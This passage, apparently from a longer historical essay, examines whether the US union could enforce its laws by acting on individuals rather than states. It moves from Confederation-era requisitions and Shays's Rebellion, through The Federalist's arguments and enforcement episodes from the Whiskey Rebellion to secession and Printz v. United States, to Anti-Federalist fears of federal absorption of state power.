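Their disagreement depends on an assumption in the worked example, that Congress produces 2 for every 1 it receives. If Congress wasted money and produced only 0.8, the states would be better off if nobody paid, and withholding money would be a useful check. The example cannot settle which figure is closer to the truth. The default on the French debt is some evidence for Dougherty, since the states had incurred that debt together and Congress could not pay it. Either way, Sobel's defence treats the states' ability to withhold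 money as a strength of the system, which does not contradict Hamilton's claim about their behaviour.

### Taxpayers who could not or would not pay

Roger Brown's *Redeeming the Republic*, the source of the 663-dollar figure, argues that many states tried to comply, laying heavy taxes after the war partly to meet requisitions, but gave way when taxpayers resisted. A History Cooperative essay puts taxes between 1781 and 1790 at three or four times their colonial average. Coin was scarce, especially in the countryside, so even a farmer with good land and a full barn could be unable to pay.

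Massachusetts is the best-known case. Williamson (2021), in *Taxation and the Origins of the Constitution*, describes how its legislature imposed its heaviest direct tax in coin to date to pay the state's share of the 1785 requisition, along with state debts. About a third was to come from a poll tax, which charged rich and poor men the same. In what became known as Shays's Rebellion, armed farmers closed courthouses across the state in the autumn of 1786. In January 1787 they marched on the federal armoury at Springfield, where the state's forces drove them off. That April, 74 per cent of the legislators lost their seats, and the new legislature imposed no state taxes in 1787.

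New Hampshire's legislators also retreated. According to Macmillan's textbook, two hundred armed men surrounded them in 1786 to protest against taxes. The militia drove the protesters off, but the assembly then backed away from an order to take defaulters to court. New Jersey and Connecticut had voted to ignore the 1785 requisition. New Jersey objected that its citizens held an unusually large part of the public debt and that the state was already paying them interest.

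If Brown is right, a federal tax on the same farmers would have met the same obstacle. Massachusetts already ruled individuals directly, through collectors, sheriffs and courts, and it still needed troops and failed to get the money. In its 1786 circular, the Board of Treasury also blamed the kind of tax, complaining that the states placed "too much reliance" on direct taxation, which depended on the diligence and honesty of the collectors. Moving the tax from state to federal officers would not by itself have given farmers the coin to pay it. Hamilton's preference for import duties addressed this problem better than direct rule did.

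But Brown's account doesn't fully excuse the states. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty 1999) concludes that they had enough resources to fund a national army and did not contribute them. Ferguson's figures help reconcile the two views. Virginia took in $4,660,000 in the years after the war, but only $1,290,000 of that was coin; the rest was certificates and commodities. The states could raise a good deal of revenue, but mostly in forms that Congress could not send to Paris or Amsterdam, and they were reluctant to part with the coin they did collect.

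A federal legislature might also have resisted demands for tax relief for longer than the state assemblies did. Voters elected most of those assemblies every year, and the History Cooperative's essay stresses that the framers deliberately made the new government less responsive to such demands. To that extent, the Constitution could improve tax collection for a reason unrelated to whether the government ruled states or individuals.

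### The older confederacies

*The Federalist* also drew on history. Numbers 18 to 20 were based on notes Madison made on ancient and modern confederacies in 1786, before the Philadelphia convention. In number 20, Publius called experience "the oracle of truth" and said its answers should be conclusive where they are unequivocal, but the answers from these confederacies were not unequivocal.

The Greek examples in number 18 are the weakest. Publius likened the Amphictyonic Council to Congress, because its deputies represented cities, and described how Athens, Sparta and Thebes dominated it in turn. The historian E. A. Freeman objected in his *History of Federal Government* (1863) that the Council was a religious body concerned with the temple at Delphi, not a federal government. The Achaean League of the third and second centuries BC was a real union, but Publius admitted that little was known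 of how it worked and that its cities were governed with more moderation and justice than cities that stood alone. Macedon and then Rome divided its members and destroyed it, which a stronger constitution might not have prevented.

Number 19 discusses the German Empire, the union of several hundred princes, bishops and cities that lasted until 1806. Publius wrote that its laws "are addressed to sovereigns" and described a history of ignored requisitions and bloody attempts to enforce them. His best example was Donauwörth, a free city that the Empire outlawed after its people attacked an abbot's procession. The Duke of Bavaria arrived with ten thousand troops to carry out the sentence and kept the city for himself.

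Modern historians think better of the Empire than *The Federalist* did. Peter Wilson's *Heart of Europe* (2016) describes a working legal order that settled many conflicts through negotiation and its courts, and helped small members survive beside large ones. It rejects the older view of the Empire as a failed state. Members also paid most of the taxes that the imperial diet voted for defence against the Ottomans in the late sixteenth century, when they feared invasion. Using force against a member did not always break up the union. In 1719 troops from Hanover and Brunswick occupied Mecklenburg on an imperial court's authority, after its duke had violated his nobles' rights, and the Empire survived. But when the Empire sent an army against Prussia in 1757, Frederick the Great routed it and its French allies at Rossbach. Madison's image of a cobweb that held the weak but not the strong fits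 the Empire quite well.

Federalist No. 20 describes the Dutch Republic, a union of seven provinces that each owed a fixed share of common costs. Holland, by far the richest, paid more than half. Publius reported that the willing provinces often paid first and recovered the money from the others afterwards, sometimes "at the point of the bayonet". He called this "practicable, though dreadful" where one member is stronger than all the rest together, but impracticable in a union like the American one, with several strong members. He thereby conceded that whether a league can collect from unwilling members depends on how power is distributed among them.

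Modern historians judge the Dutch Republic, too, more favourably than Publius did. Marjolein 't Hart's *The Making of a Bourgeois State* (1993) shows that the provinces raised very large sums for their long war with Spain, and borrowed cheaply, under a decentralised system. Each province paid particular regiments itself, so much of the money never passed through a common treasury. Publius was writing in December 1787, when the Republic's constitution looked as bad as it ever had. Nearly three months earlier, a Prussian army had invaded to end a civil conflict there.

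Publius discussed leagues that had lasted, but he tended to discount the successful ones. Number 16 praises the Lycian and Achaean leagues as the ancient unions most free from legislation for states. Number 19 says that the Swiss cantons, which people cited as a stable league, scarcely amounted to a confederacy. If a league that works does not count as a league, no example can refute the argument. Publius explained that the German Empire survived because its weak members feared their neighbours. He may be right, but this means that a league can last for centuries in the right surroundings.

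Number 20 ends with a more general claim, that "a government over governments" is "a solecism in theory", meaning a contradiction in terms. This claim is about what the word "government" means, so history cannot prove it. Publius added that in practice such a government replaces law with violence, which can be checked against history. That happened at Donauwörth, but the Empire's courts settled many other disputes without troops.

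The record therefore supports the claim that states are unwilling to comply much better than the claim that peaceful compulsion is impossible. American states often failed to pay, even when they could have paid more, and they paid least readily when the benefit went elsewhere. There is almost no American evidence on compulsion, because Congress never seriously tried to compel a state by any means. The European cases suggest that a league can sometimes make a weak member comply through courts and pressure from its neighbours, often backed by soldiers, but that it has little power over a strong one.

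## How direct rules change enforcement, and how the change was tested

Hamilton expected state governments' reluctance to matter less under the Constitution, because a state would have to act against a federal law to defeat it. He did not expect the states to become more cooperative. In *The Federalist 16* he considered the objection that a hostile state could obstruct a law for individuals just as it could ignore a requisition, so the union would end up using force either way. He replied that this overlooked the difference between "mere non compliance" and "a direct and active resistance".

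### Doing nothing and openly resisting

If a measure needs a state law to take effect, state legislators can defeat it by choosing "not to act or to act evasively." They can pass an act that looks like compliance but brings in very little. Such neglect doesn't alarm citizens, and Hamilton thought state leaders might even win credit for it by citing some temporary advantage.

Anyone who wants to stop a federal officer from collecting New York's 90,000 dollars from its farmers has to arrest the officer, free a farmer whom a federal court has jailed, or call out the militia. Anyone who does this publicly defies a law that binds him personally, and a federal court can try him for it.

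Direct rule also eases two other difficulties with requisitions. Congress no longer has to judge whether New York is unable or unwilling to pay, since a court can hear each farmer's plea. Connecticut's legislature also can't follow New York's in defaulting, because Connecticut's farmers owe the tax whatever their legislators think. Hamilton's distinction covers only what state governments do, though, and taxpayers can still copy one another.

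Hamilton also exaggerated how blatant the obstruction would be. He wrote that a state could interrupt a federal law only by "an open and violent exertion of an unconstitutional power". But a state judge can free a federal prisoner with a written order, and a legislature can let merchants sue customs officers for their goods. Wisconsin and South Carolina later tried these methods. They acted openly, as he predicted, but without violence, which made it harder to persuade the public that they were usurping power.

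### What Hamilton assumed about judges, citizens and magistrates

Hamilton argued that a hostile majority in a state legislature could not obstruct federal law without the support of the courts and most of the people. He expected judges to declare the legislature's resolutions void, as contrary to the supreme law of the land, unless the judges were conspiring with the legislature.

Hamilton also relied on the people to be "enlightened enough to distinguish between a legal exercise and an illegal usurpation", and then to take the union's side. James Wilson of Pennsylvania had given the convention some reason to hope for this on 31 May 1787, when, according to the Quill Project's records, he said that opposition to federal measures had come much more from state officers than from the people at large. The tax revolts of 1786 suggest otherwise, at least where the federal measure was a demand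 for coin. Hamilton made an exception for "a tyrannical exercise" of federal authority, which he expected would make resistance less risky for the state's leaders.

Hamilton also assumed that local magistrates would enforce federal law against ordinary offenders as readily as state law, since both were the law of the land. The union could call on more resources than any single state to put down a riot or a local insurrection. But he wrote that no form of government could always avoid or control the "mortal feuds" that sometimes spread through a whole nation or a large part of it, and that these usually ended in revolution or the break-up of a country.

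This is a large concession, because Hamilton had condemned the Confederation for having war as its only remedy. His remaining claim is that direct rule makes war rarer, since the union would have to fight or give up only when a rebellion had wide support, not whenever a state defaulted. He gave no test for telling in advance which rebellions were small enough to suppress.

### Courts, marshals and borrowed jails

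Article VI of the Constitution made federal laws consistent with it "the supreme Law of the Land" and bound the judges in every state to follow them. It also required state legislators and officers to swear to support the Constitution. The Judiciary Act of 1789 created federal district courts, each with a marshal to carry out its orders and an attorney to prosecute offenders. The Act also let the Supreme Court review certain state court judgments that rejected a claim under federal law.

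Oliver Ellsworth, the Act's main author, had defended the design in Connecticut's ratifying convention on 7 January 1788. In *Oliver Ellsworth Speech*, he said everyone agreed that the union needed some power to coerce, and the only question was whether it should be "a coercion of law or a coercion of arms". Like Madison, he objected that an army would punish the innocent with the guilty. He thought people would accept a court's judgment because they could see that it was fair to single out the person who had broken the law.

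Ellsworth wanted judges to strike down federal laws that exceeded Congress's powers and state laws that intruded on those powers. But he admitted that if the union and the states wanted to fight, "no frame of government can possibly prevent it". He thought it was enough that the Constitution put every reasonable check in the way of a fight and did not force one. He expected a federal measure to fail if all the states opposed it, but he found that much less troubling than the existing system, in which a single state could block what the rest had agreed.

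Madison had wanted a national veto over state laws, as a stronger safeguard than courts. On 31 May, the day the delegates set aside the clause on using force against states, they agreed without debate to a veto over state laws that conflicted with the articles of union. They later rejected the veto by what Madison called "a bare majority". He complained to Jefferson that it was easier to prevent a bad law than to have a court declare it void afterwards, particularly when the injured person could not afford to take a state to the Supreme Court.

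Hamilton also expected the new government to use the states' own officers. In *The Federalist 27*, he wrote that it could "employ the ordinary magistracy" of each state, and that state legislatures, courts and magistrates would be "rendered auxiliary to the enforcement of its laws". He thought people would then stop noticing which government a law came from and would obey federal law out of habit. He expected the union to need less force as people dealt with it more often in everyday life.

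In the Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997), Justice Antonin Scalia recounts how Congress responded when a state declined to help. In September 1789 the federal government had marshals but no jails, so Congress recommended that the states hold federal prisoners and offered 50 cents a month for each. Georgia refused, and in 1791 Congress authorised the marshal in any such state to rent a temporary jail. The union had to pay some rent, but under the Articles a refusal like Georgia's could have stopped the whole measure.

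### The Whiskey Rebellion, 1794

In 1791 Congress taxed distilled spirits on the recommendation of Hamilton, by then Secretary of the Treasury. Federal officers collected the tax from distillers. Farmers in western Pennsylvania turned much of their grain into whiskey, which was easier to carry over the mountains. Some of them attacked the collectors. In July 1794 a federal marshal arrived with orders for distillers to appear in court in Philadelphia. Within days, several hundred armed men burned down the house of the regional tax inspector, John Neville.

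The law allowed President Washington to call out the militia once a federal judge had certified that the courts and marshals could not cope. James Wilson, now a Supreme Court justice, certified this in August. Washington ordered the rebels to disperse, sent commissioners to offer them an amnesty, and then called up nearly 13,000 men from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia. The resistance collapsed before the militia arrived. Juries convicted two men of treason, and Washington pardoned both.

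The federal courts, backed by an army, therefore coerced individual distillers and rioters, and nobody punished Pennsylvania itself. The state's governor, Thomas Mifflin, doubted at first that soldiers were needed, but he supplied his share of them. The episode fits Hamilton's account of a local insurrection well, but it does not test what would happen if a state government sided with the rebels. Washington's army also consisted of state militia, so he needed governors to cooperate.

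Resistance in Kentucky was less dramatic but a bigger problem for Hamilton's argument. The historian Mary K. Bonsteel Tachau showed in 1982 that distillers there largely avoided the tax for years, while the government struggled to find a lawyer who would serve as its attorney. Even without a legislature obstructing it, a direct rule can fail if enough individuals ignore it and nobody nearby will prosecute.

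### South Carolina and the tariff, 1832 to 1833

Federal customs officers collected import duties, the tax Hamilton had preferred, from merchants at the ports. South Carolina's leaders believed that high tariffs sacrificed the cotton-growing South to northern manufacturers, but they could not stop their collection by doing nothing. In November 1832 a state convention declared the tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void within the state from February 1833. It also barred appeals to the US Supreme Court in cases about its decision. The legislature then let importers sue in state court to recover goods that customs officers had seized for unpaid duties, and required jurors in such cases to swear to uphold nullification.

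President Andrew Jackson answered in December with a proclamation warning South Carolinians that disunion by armed force was treason. The next month, in a message to Congress that James Buchanan later quoted in his *Fourth Annual Message*, he said that the people of one state could not release themselves "at will" from their obligations. Congress passed the Force Act in March 1833. It let Jackson move a custom house to a ship or a harbour fort, where state officers could not easily reach the goods. Collectors could insist on cash, and federal officers sued in state court could move the case to federal court. Jackson could use troops if these measures failed.

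The Force Act shows how a government can plan to enforce a tax in a hostile state without punishing the state itself. Importers would pay before they got their cargoes, and officers would arrest anyone who interfered. The government did not have to coerce anyone. Congress had also passed a new tariff that would reduce duties over the next nine years, and South Carolina withdrew its nullification of the old ones. Its convention then nullified the Force Act, but by then the nullification made little practical difference.

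No other state had joined South Carolina, and thousands of its citizens had organised in support of the union. This fits fairly well with Hamilton's expectation that people would resist a state's usurpation. But South Carolina got lower duties as well as a threat, so it is hard to tell which ended the crisis.

### Wisconsin and the Fugitive Slave Act

Hamilton's argument is about whether a union can enforce its rules, and it applies equally to unjust rules. The Constitution required states to hand over people who had escaped from slavery, and Congress passed laws in 1793 and 1850 to enforce this. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court indicated that states could leave enforcement to federal officers. Several northern legislatures then forbade state officials to help or to let their jails be used. So in the 1850 Act, Congress relied on federal commissioners and marshals, and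 let them order bystanders to assist.

In March 1854, Sherman Booth, an abolitionist editor in Milwaukee, helped rouse the crowd that broke open a jail and freed Joshua Glover, who had escaped from slavery in Missouri. A federal marshal, Stephen Ableman, arrested Booth. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the 1850 Act unconstitutional and released him. A federal court later convicted him and sentenced him to a month in jail and a $1,000 fine, and the state court released him again. It then told its clerk not to send the case record to the US Supreme Court.

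The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, holding unanimously in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859) that a state court could not release a prisoner in federal custody. Wisconsin's legislature called the decision void, and the state's supreme court never carried it out. Federal officers still rearrested Booth in 1860 and held him in Milwaukee's custom house. His supporters broke him out that summer, and marshals caught him again in October. President Buchanan pardoned him shortly before leaving office.

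Federal officers coerced Booth without fining, blockading or invading Wisconsin. But Hamilton had counted on judges to resist a lawless legislature, and in Wisconsin the state's highest judges led the obstruction. They believed they were upholding the Constitution, and many citizens agreed. Those citizens would have counted the Act among the "tyrannical" uses of federal power for which Hamilton had made an exception. The union could enforce its law directly against Booth because it had its own court and marshals, and a building to hold him in.

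Enforcement elsewhere was uneven. Buchanan falsely claimed in December 1860 that his administration had enforced the Act in every contested case, though often at considerable expense. In September 1858 a crowd in Wellington, Ohio, freed John Price from the men who had seized him, and he escaped to Canada. Federal prosecutors convicted two of the rescuers, so the government could punish people for obstructing the law even when it could not get the result the law required.

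### Secession

Buchanan sent Congress his message on 3 December 1860, less than three weeks before South Carolina declared that it had left the union. He denied that any state had a right to secede, but believed he could do little about it. The federal judge, attorney and marshal in South Carolina had all resigned. The laws of 1795 and 1807 let him use the army to help a marshal enforce a court's orders, but South Carolina now had no working federal court and no marshal. Even with a marshal, he wrote, the whole population would form "one solid combination to resist him". Federal officers were usually local people, so if a state's citizens refused to serve, the offices would stand empty without anyone attacking them.

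He then concluded that Congress could not use force to keep a state in the union, because coercing a state meant making war on it. He quoted Madison's speech of 31 May 1787, which likened force against a state to a declaration of war. He said that the convention had unanimously postponed the clause on force and that he believed nobody ever proposed it again.

The quotation is accurate but misleading. The Quill Project's text of the speech includes an earlier sentence, which Buchanan left out, that limited Madison's doubts to force against people "collectively and not individually". Madison did not deny that a government could use force against people who broke its laws. The finished Constitution allowed Congress to call out the militia to execute federal law and suppress insurrections. Buchanan was also wrong about the clause, since a version of it returned in the New Jersey Plan.

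Buchanan's own message contained most of the answer to his argument. He wrote that the federal government "acts directly upon the individual citizens of every State", and he quoted a later statement by Madison that the government had physical force at its command. In January 1861 he told Congress that he had no right to make aggressive war on a state, but could use force defensively against people who resisted federal officers. Still, he was right that the convention had rejected a power to punish states as such. He also had a serious practical worry about how the union would govern a conquered state, and whether it would have to hold it "as a province".

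After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in Charleston harbour, Abraham Lincoln called out 75,000 militia in *A Proclamation*, of 15 April 1861. In legal form, he treated the Confederacy as a much larger Whiskey Rebellion. He named seven states, but only as the places where people were obstructing the law. He attributed the obstruction to "combinations too powerful to be suppressed by the ordinary course of judicial proceedings", a phrase from the militia law that Wilson had also used about the whiskey rebels. Lincoln addressed his order to "the persons composing the combinations" rather than to any state, and gave them twenty days to go home.

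This is closer to Madison's position than Buchanan's reading was, but Lincoln could not fight the whole war that way. Four days later he proclaimed a blockade, which stopped the trade of loyal and rebel merchants alike. That August, as he recalled in an 1863 document in *Proclamations*, he declared nearly all the "inhabitants" of the rebelling states to be in insurrection, whatever they had done individually. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four and allowed the navy to treat the property of people living in Confederate territory as enemy property. In 1867, Congress put ten states under military commanders until they met its conditions for readmission, so for a time the union did hold them much as Buchanan had feared.

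The law described the people being coerced as individual rebels, but the union's armies were fighting eleven organised state governments and their populations. Lincoln still depended on states for the first soldiers he called up, and the governors of several slave states refused to send any. Hamilton had predicted that neighbouring states would join one that the union attacked, and Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Arkansas seceded after Lincoln's call. An editor's note to the *Proclamation Calling Militia and Convening Congress* says they would have seceded after Fort Sumter anyway. That may be too confident, because the attack on the fort and Lincoln's call came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Virginia's convention rejected secession on 4 April and voted for it on 17 April, after both events.

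Hamilton conceded in *The Federalist 16* that no constitution could control a conflict as large as secession, so secession does not refute his argument. But it does show how much he conceded, because federal courts contributed little to the outcome in the seceding states. The union survived because it won a war in which more than 600,000 soldiers died.

### Orders to state legislatures and sheriffs

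The Constitution gave Congress power over individuals, but the founders left it less clear whether Congress could still give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court first ruled directly on this in *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress had required each state to either regulate the disposal of radioactive waste produced within its borders or take ownership of it. The Court held that Congress could not compel a state to do either, and that the framers had given Congress "the power to regulate individuals, not States". Lawyers call such compulsion "commandeering".

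In *Printz*, the Court extended the rule to state and local officers. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a reasonable effort to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready in 1998. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, challenged the law, and the Court sided with them by five votes to four. Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that Congress would gain enormous power if it could use the police of fifty states at no cost to itself.

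The justices disagreed about Hamilton's statement in *The Federalist 27* that state officers would be "auxiliary" to federal enforcement. Justice David Souter, who said that *The Federalist* decided the case for him, took the passage to mean that Congress could require state officers to help. Scalia replied that Hamilton's list of auxiliaries began with state legislatures, which Souter agreed Congress could not command. Scalia thought the passage meant only that state officials must not obstruct federal law. Souter wrote, "I doubt that Hamilton's English was quite as bad as all that", since nobody calls a person an auxiliary merely for staying out of the way. He thought Congress could command executive officers but not legislators because an executive officer carries out laws that others have made, while a legislator has to be free to decide what the law should be.

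Souter has the more natural reading of the word, but the passage does not settle the case, because Hamilton was predicting that state officers would help and did not discuss what Congress could do if they refused. Elsewhere in *The Federalist* he suggested paying state officers to collect federal taxes, which Scalia took to mean that he expected them to work by agreement. Early practice is also disputed. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed to laws of the 1790s that gave state courts and their clerks duties in naturalising immigrants and fined clerks who neglected some of those duties. Scalia answered that this was work for courts, which had always applied other governments' laws, and that states may have consented to it.

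Stevens's more basic objection was that the founders had abandoned requisitions because they worked badly, not to protect state officers from federal orders. This seems right about *The Federalist 15* and *16*. Hamilton argued that a court had no peaceful way to punish a state, but a court can fine or jail a sheriff. His argument is therefore a reason not to rely on orders to legislatures, but it doesn't justify forbidding orders to sheriffs. The case for *Printz* has to rest on the independence of the states, which Scalia also defended at length. In *Justice Scalia and the Printz Case*, published the year after the ruling, Gene Nichol called the ruling unfortunate on many fronts and described Scalia in the subtitle as an "occasional originalist".

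Justice Stephen Breyer added that Switzerland, Germany and the European Union have their member governments carry out many central laws, partly because they believe this protects local independence better than a large central bureaucracy would. Scalia thought such comparisons irrelevant to interpreting the American Constitution and noted that *The Federalist* had already rejected similar systems. The comparisons do matter to Hamilton's broader claim, because they suggest that a union can rely on its members' officials without collapsing into war.

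The Court has kept to its rule, holding in 2018 that Congress could not direct states to prohibit sports gambling, after which a number of states legalised it, as John Dinan notes in his introduction to *Printz v. United States*. Congress can still ban an activity itself, pay states to cooperate, or attach conditions to federal grants. Unlike the Confederation, it can therefore withhold money that states badly want.

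A state may therefore lawfully refuse to help enforce a federal law, which can matter a great deal if the union has few officers of its own. Even under direct rule, a state can defeat a law by doing nothing unless the union can do the work itself or pay someone else to do it. The union came closest to this with import duties, because a few officers at a port could collect a great deal of money. In December 1860, after the federal judge, attorney and marshal had resigned, Buchanan reported that the custom house in Charleston was still collecting duties as before. That ended when South Carolina's government took over the custom house and organised for war. By then the state was openly resisting the union, and it had enough support at home and among its neighbours that the union could restore its authority only by fighting.

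## Whether direct authority stays limited

The Anti-Federalists mainly feared that direct rule would work too well. They argued that a union with its own taxes, officers and courts would no longer need the states and would in time absorb their powers. Two pseudonymous writers, Brutus and the Federal Farmer, made this case most carefully. Brutus published his essays in New York from October 1787. Historians have often identified him, without proof, as Robert Yates, a judge who had left the Philadelphia convention early because he opposed its plan. The Federal Farmer, whose identity is also uncertain, wrote a series of public letters.

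Brutus and the Federal Farmer both accepted much of Hamilton's case. In *Brutus, no. 7*, Brutus wrote that a power to ask for money without any means of collecting it "could not be relied upon". In *Observations Leading to a Fair Examination of the System Of Government*, the Federal Farmer saw little merit in a league whose congress could only advise, but he also rejected merging the states into one government. He wanted "partial consolidation", with a general government for foreign affairs, trade, the armed forces and a few internal matters such as the coinage, while the states kept ordinary justice and internal taxes. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a government with direct rule would keep to a list of subjects, and less about whether a union needed any direct rule.

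### How a tax could absorb a state

Congress would need no help from the states to carry out its powers, and its laws would override theirs. Brutus concluded in *Brutus, no. 1* that the new government was, as far as its powers extended, "a complete one, and not a confederation". He thought the power to tax mattered most, because it would eventually bring almost every other power with it. The Constitution barred the states from issuing paper money and, without the consent of Congress, from taxing imports. The states would have to rely mainly on direct taxes, which Congress could also levy.

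If a New York farmer could find only ten dollars in coin a year, he could not pay both eight dollars in tax to Congress and five to the state. *Brutus 6* argued that Congress would then have to suspend the state tax to collect its own. The Constitution let Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers, so the states would be unable to raise "one shilling" without its permission. A state that could not pay its judges and officers would stop governing, even if it was never formally abolished.

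Congress would also need people to collect the tax. To tax cider, Brutus wrote, it might have to license the mills or send officers to measure what they made. Federal courts would try the cases that followed, and he expected these courts, with their fixed federal salaries, to take over the work of the state courts. Each step follows from wanting to collect a lawful tax, so none of them requires bad faith. Brutus added that people with power always try to increase it, and that federal officials would find the states "a clog upon the wheels". Fear of an uprising might restrain them until they had enough money and troops.

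In October Brutus had been more cautious, saying he did not mean that the Constitution would justify a law repealing a state's taxes. By late December he treated the suspension of state taxes as inevitable whenever people could not or would not pay both governments. His argument also assumed that direct taxes could never raise much. That was reasonable a year after Shays's Rebellion, but less so in a richer country where both governments could tax the same farmer without ruining him.

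The Federal Farmer made a different argument in *Federal Farmer 17*, one that did not depend on money running short. He distinguished how much power a union has from how the union uses that power. He thought the union's dependence on the states kept it within bounds, and that direct rule would remove this dependence even if Congress never exceeded its listed powers. With a direct tax, for example, the money would still come in even if a state legislature failed to meet for years.

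### Whether the means can have limits if the ends do

Hamilton seemed to confirm the fear in *The Federalist 23*. He wrote that "the means ought to be proportioned to the end", and that whoever is responsible for a task must have the means to do it. Since nobody can foresee every danger to a nation, he argued, there should be "no constitutional shackles" on the power to defend it. That power covered raising armies, building fleets and paying for both. He still wanted the Constitution to divide the subjects of government between the union and the states, with each having full authority over its own. He told critics to ask whether the new government's structure made it trustworthy instead of complaining about the extent of its powers.

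This leaves the list of subjects as the only limit, and almost anything can affect defence. A government that may raise any sum for defence may tax cider, inspect mills and punish farmers who hide their barrels.

Brutus quoted the passage and replied that if means must match ends, the states need sufficient means too, because they have courts to run and debts to pay. A rule that gives the union everything it might need could leave the states nothing. He wanted each government to have some revenue that the other could not claim. This is a good answer to Hamilton's axiom, which supports unlimited power for one government only if no other government needs the same resources for essential work.

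The Federal Farmer pointed to England, where the king made war but had to ask the House of Commons for money. He argued that a nation must be able to find the means of defence, but that whoever conducts the defence need not control those means. His plan let Congress collect import duties. For any more money, Congress would send requisitions to the states, and it would collect directly, with interest, only where a state failed to pay within a set time. State legislatures representing a majority of the people could also block a requisition or an excise law. He thought it safer to begin with too little power, because adding more later would be far easier than taking it back.

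He defended requisitions by arguing that, by his own count, the states had paid about $24 million of the $36 million Congress had requested over ten years. This is much more than the Treasury's accounts for the 1780s suggest, but he included the war years and the bounties states had paid to recruits. His plan for defaulting states resembles the New Jersey Plan and shares its weaknesses.

Massachusetts asked for a similar restriction on direct taxes when it ratified the Constitution in February 1788, and several other states followed. Madison opposed the change in a January 1789 letter, *James Madison to George Thompson*, calling the power to levy direct taxes "an essential provision". The House of Representatives rejected the amendment that August.

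### What would hold the union back

Hamilton first argued that federal politicians would not want the states' work. In *Federalist, no. 17*, he wrote that ambitious people care about commerce, finance, diplomacy and war. Local justice and "the supervision of agriculture" would bring them trouble and no glory. Even if they wanted these powers, he argued, the public would stop them, because people are more attached to what is close to them. The states would also run the ordinary courts, which visibly protect life and property and so win more loyalty than anything else a government does.

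In *The Federalist 39*, Madison separated how a government acts from how far its powers extend. The new government would be national in its operation, because it would act on individuals. It would be federal in its extent, because it would have authority only over listed subjects and leave the states "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over the rest. The distinction is sound, because a government can rule individuals directly without having power over most areas of their lives. A port authority, for example, can fine a ship's captain but has no say over his marriage. The Hoover Institution (2024) calls Madison's mixture of national and federal features a "tortured definition", but the distinction between operation and extent is clear enough.

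The harder problem is who decides where the list ends. Madison acknowledged that a tribunal "established under the general Government" would settle disputes over the boundary. He said it would decide impartially, and that without one the two sides would have to fight. He was probably right that somebody had to decide, but the tribunal would belong to the general government, which was one of the parties to the dispute.

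In *The Federalist 45*, Madison described the union's powers as "few and defined" and the states' as "numerous and indefinite". He also gave reasons to expect the balance to last. State legislatures would choose the senators and have a large part in choosing the president, so federal politicians would depend on them. The states would employ far more people than the union. Federal tax collectors would be few and mostly on the coast, and Congress would seldom impose internal taxes. When it did, it would probably let each state raise its own share first.

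The old Congress already had the right to demand unlimited sums from the states. Madison thought the states would have kept their constitutional powers even if they had always paid, and he concluded that collecting the same money directly from individuals would not destroy those powers either.

The Federal Farmer's point about method is the best reply. When a state collects a requisition, its legislature and officers keep a central role, and it can still refuse the next one. It loses both that role and the power to refuse if its citizens pay Congress directly, even if they pay the same amount. Madison showed that the size of the demand need not ruin the states, but he did not show that changing who collects it was harmless.

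Madison came closer in *The Federalist 46*, which describes what states could do against an unpopular federal measure. Citizens could refuse to help federal officers, governors could show their disapproval, and legislatures could obstruct the measure. If the union seriously threatened the states' authority, they would all resist together. He calculated that the country could support a standing army of 25,000 or 30,000 at most, about one per cent of the population. Nearly half a million militiamen, under officers loyal to the states, would oppose it.

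This is hard to reconcile with Hamilton's promise in *The Federalist 16* that direct rule would make state obstruction difficult. Both claims can hold only if the public reliably tells legitimate federal laws from abuses and helps the states resist only the abuses. Madison admitted that even a justified measure might sometimes be unpopular. The Federal Farmer complained that the states would have no lawful way to stop a harmful act of Congress, since they could only petition or, in extreme cases, resist, as any private citizen could.

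Madison's other concession matters more for what happened later. If people came to trust the union more than their states because it governed better, he wrote, nobody should stop them from giving it "most of their confidence". He expected this to do the states little harm, since the union could govern well only within a limited sphere. But on this view, the growth of federal power is not a failure of the system if the people want it. Brutus thought that losing the states meant losing liberty, whether or not the people wanted it.

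### Madison's letter to Jefferson

Madison had been franker about some of these difficulties in private. In a letter to Jefferson on 24 October 1787, he explained that the decision to act on individuals had reopened the question of who should be represented in Congress. Under the Articles, even a small state's consent had mattered, because Congress's acts had no effect there without it. Once the union could collect money from people directly, the large states argued that representation should be proportional to population. The small states insisted on equality, and the compromise gave them equal votes in the Senate, which annoyed several delegates from large states.

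Madison also doubted that anyone could draw firm lines between powers. Before the Revolution, Americans had relied on a distinction between regulating trade, which they let Parliament do, and raising money from it. Madison wrote that fair discussion had shown this line to be "absolutely undefinable". Three months later he assured New Yorkers that the union's powers were "defined". He did not quite contradict himself, because a list can name powers and still leave their limits unclear. But the unclear limits were one of Brutus's main points. Madison used the same point to argue for a federal veto over state laws, because he thought the states were more likely to intrude on the union than the reverse.

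The third difficulty was size. Madison argued that a large republic protects minorities because its many interests can seldom combine into an oppressive majority. But he told Jefferson that this held only within a sphere of "mean extent", neither too small nor too large. In too large a republic, the people might find it too hard to combine against "those entrusted with the administration". The following January, the Federal Farmer made almost the same point, that rulers can unite more easily than the people in a large territory. Madison and the Federal Farmer disagreed about whether the United States was already too large, and Madison did not explain how to tell when a republic was.

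### What happened to the list

The argument over implied powers began in earnest in 1791, when Congress debated Hamilton's proposal for a national bank. Madison opposed it, arguing that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create one. Hamilton's side won, and in 1816 Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a second bank. Two years later Maryland taxed the bank's Baltimore branch, and the branch's cashier, James McCulloch, refused to pay.

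In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the bank. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that the federal government had only the powers listed in the Constitution, but he held that Congress could use them by any appropriate means that the Constitution did not forbid, and that "necessary" did not mean indispensable. He also observed that the Constitution had dropped the word "expressly", which the Articles had used to limit Congress to the powers they named. His reasoning was close to Hamilton's principle in *The Federalist 23*. Marshall then ruled that Maryland could not tax the bank, because a power to tax could be a power to destroy. Brutus had feared that Congress would use its own power to tax to destroy the states.

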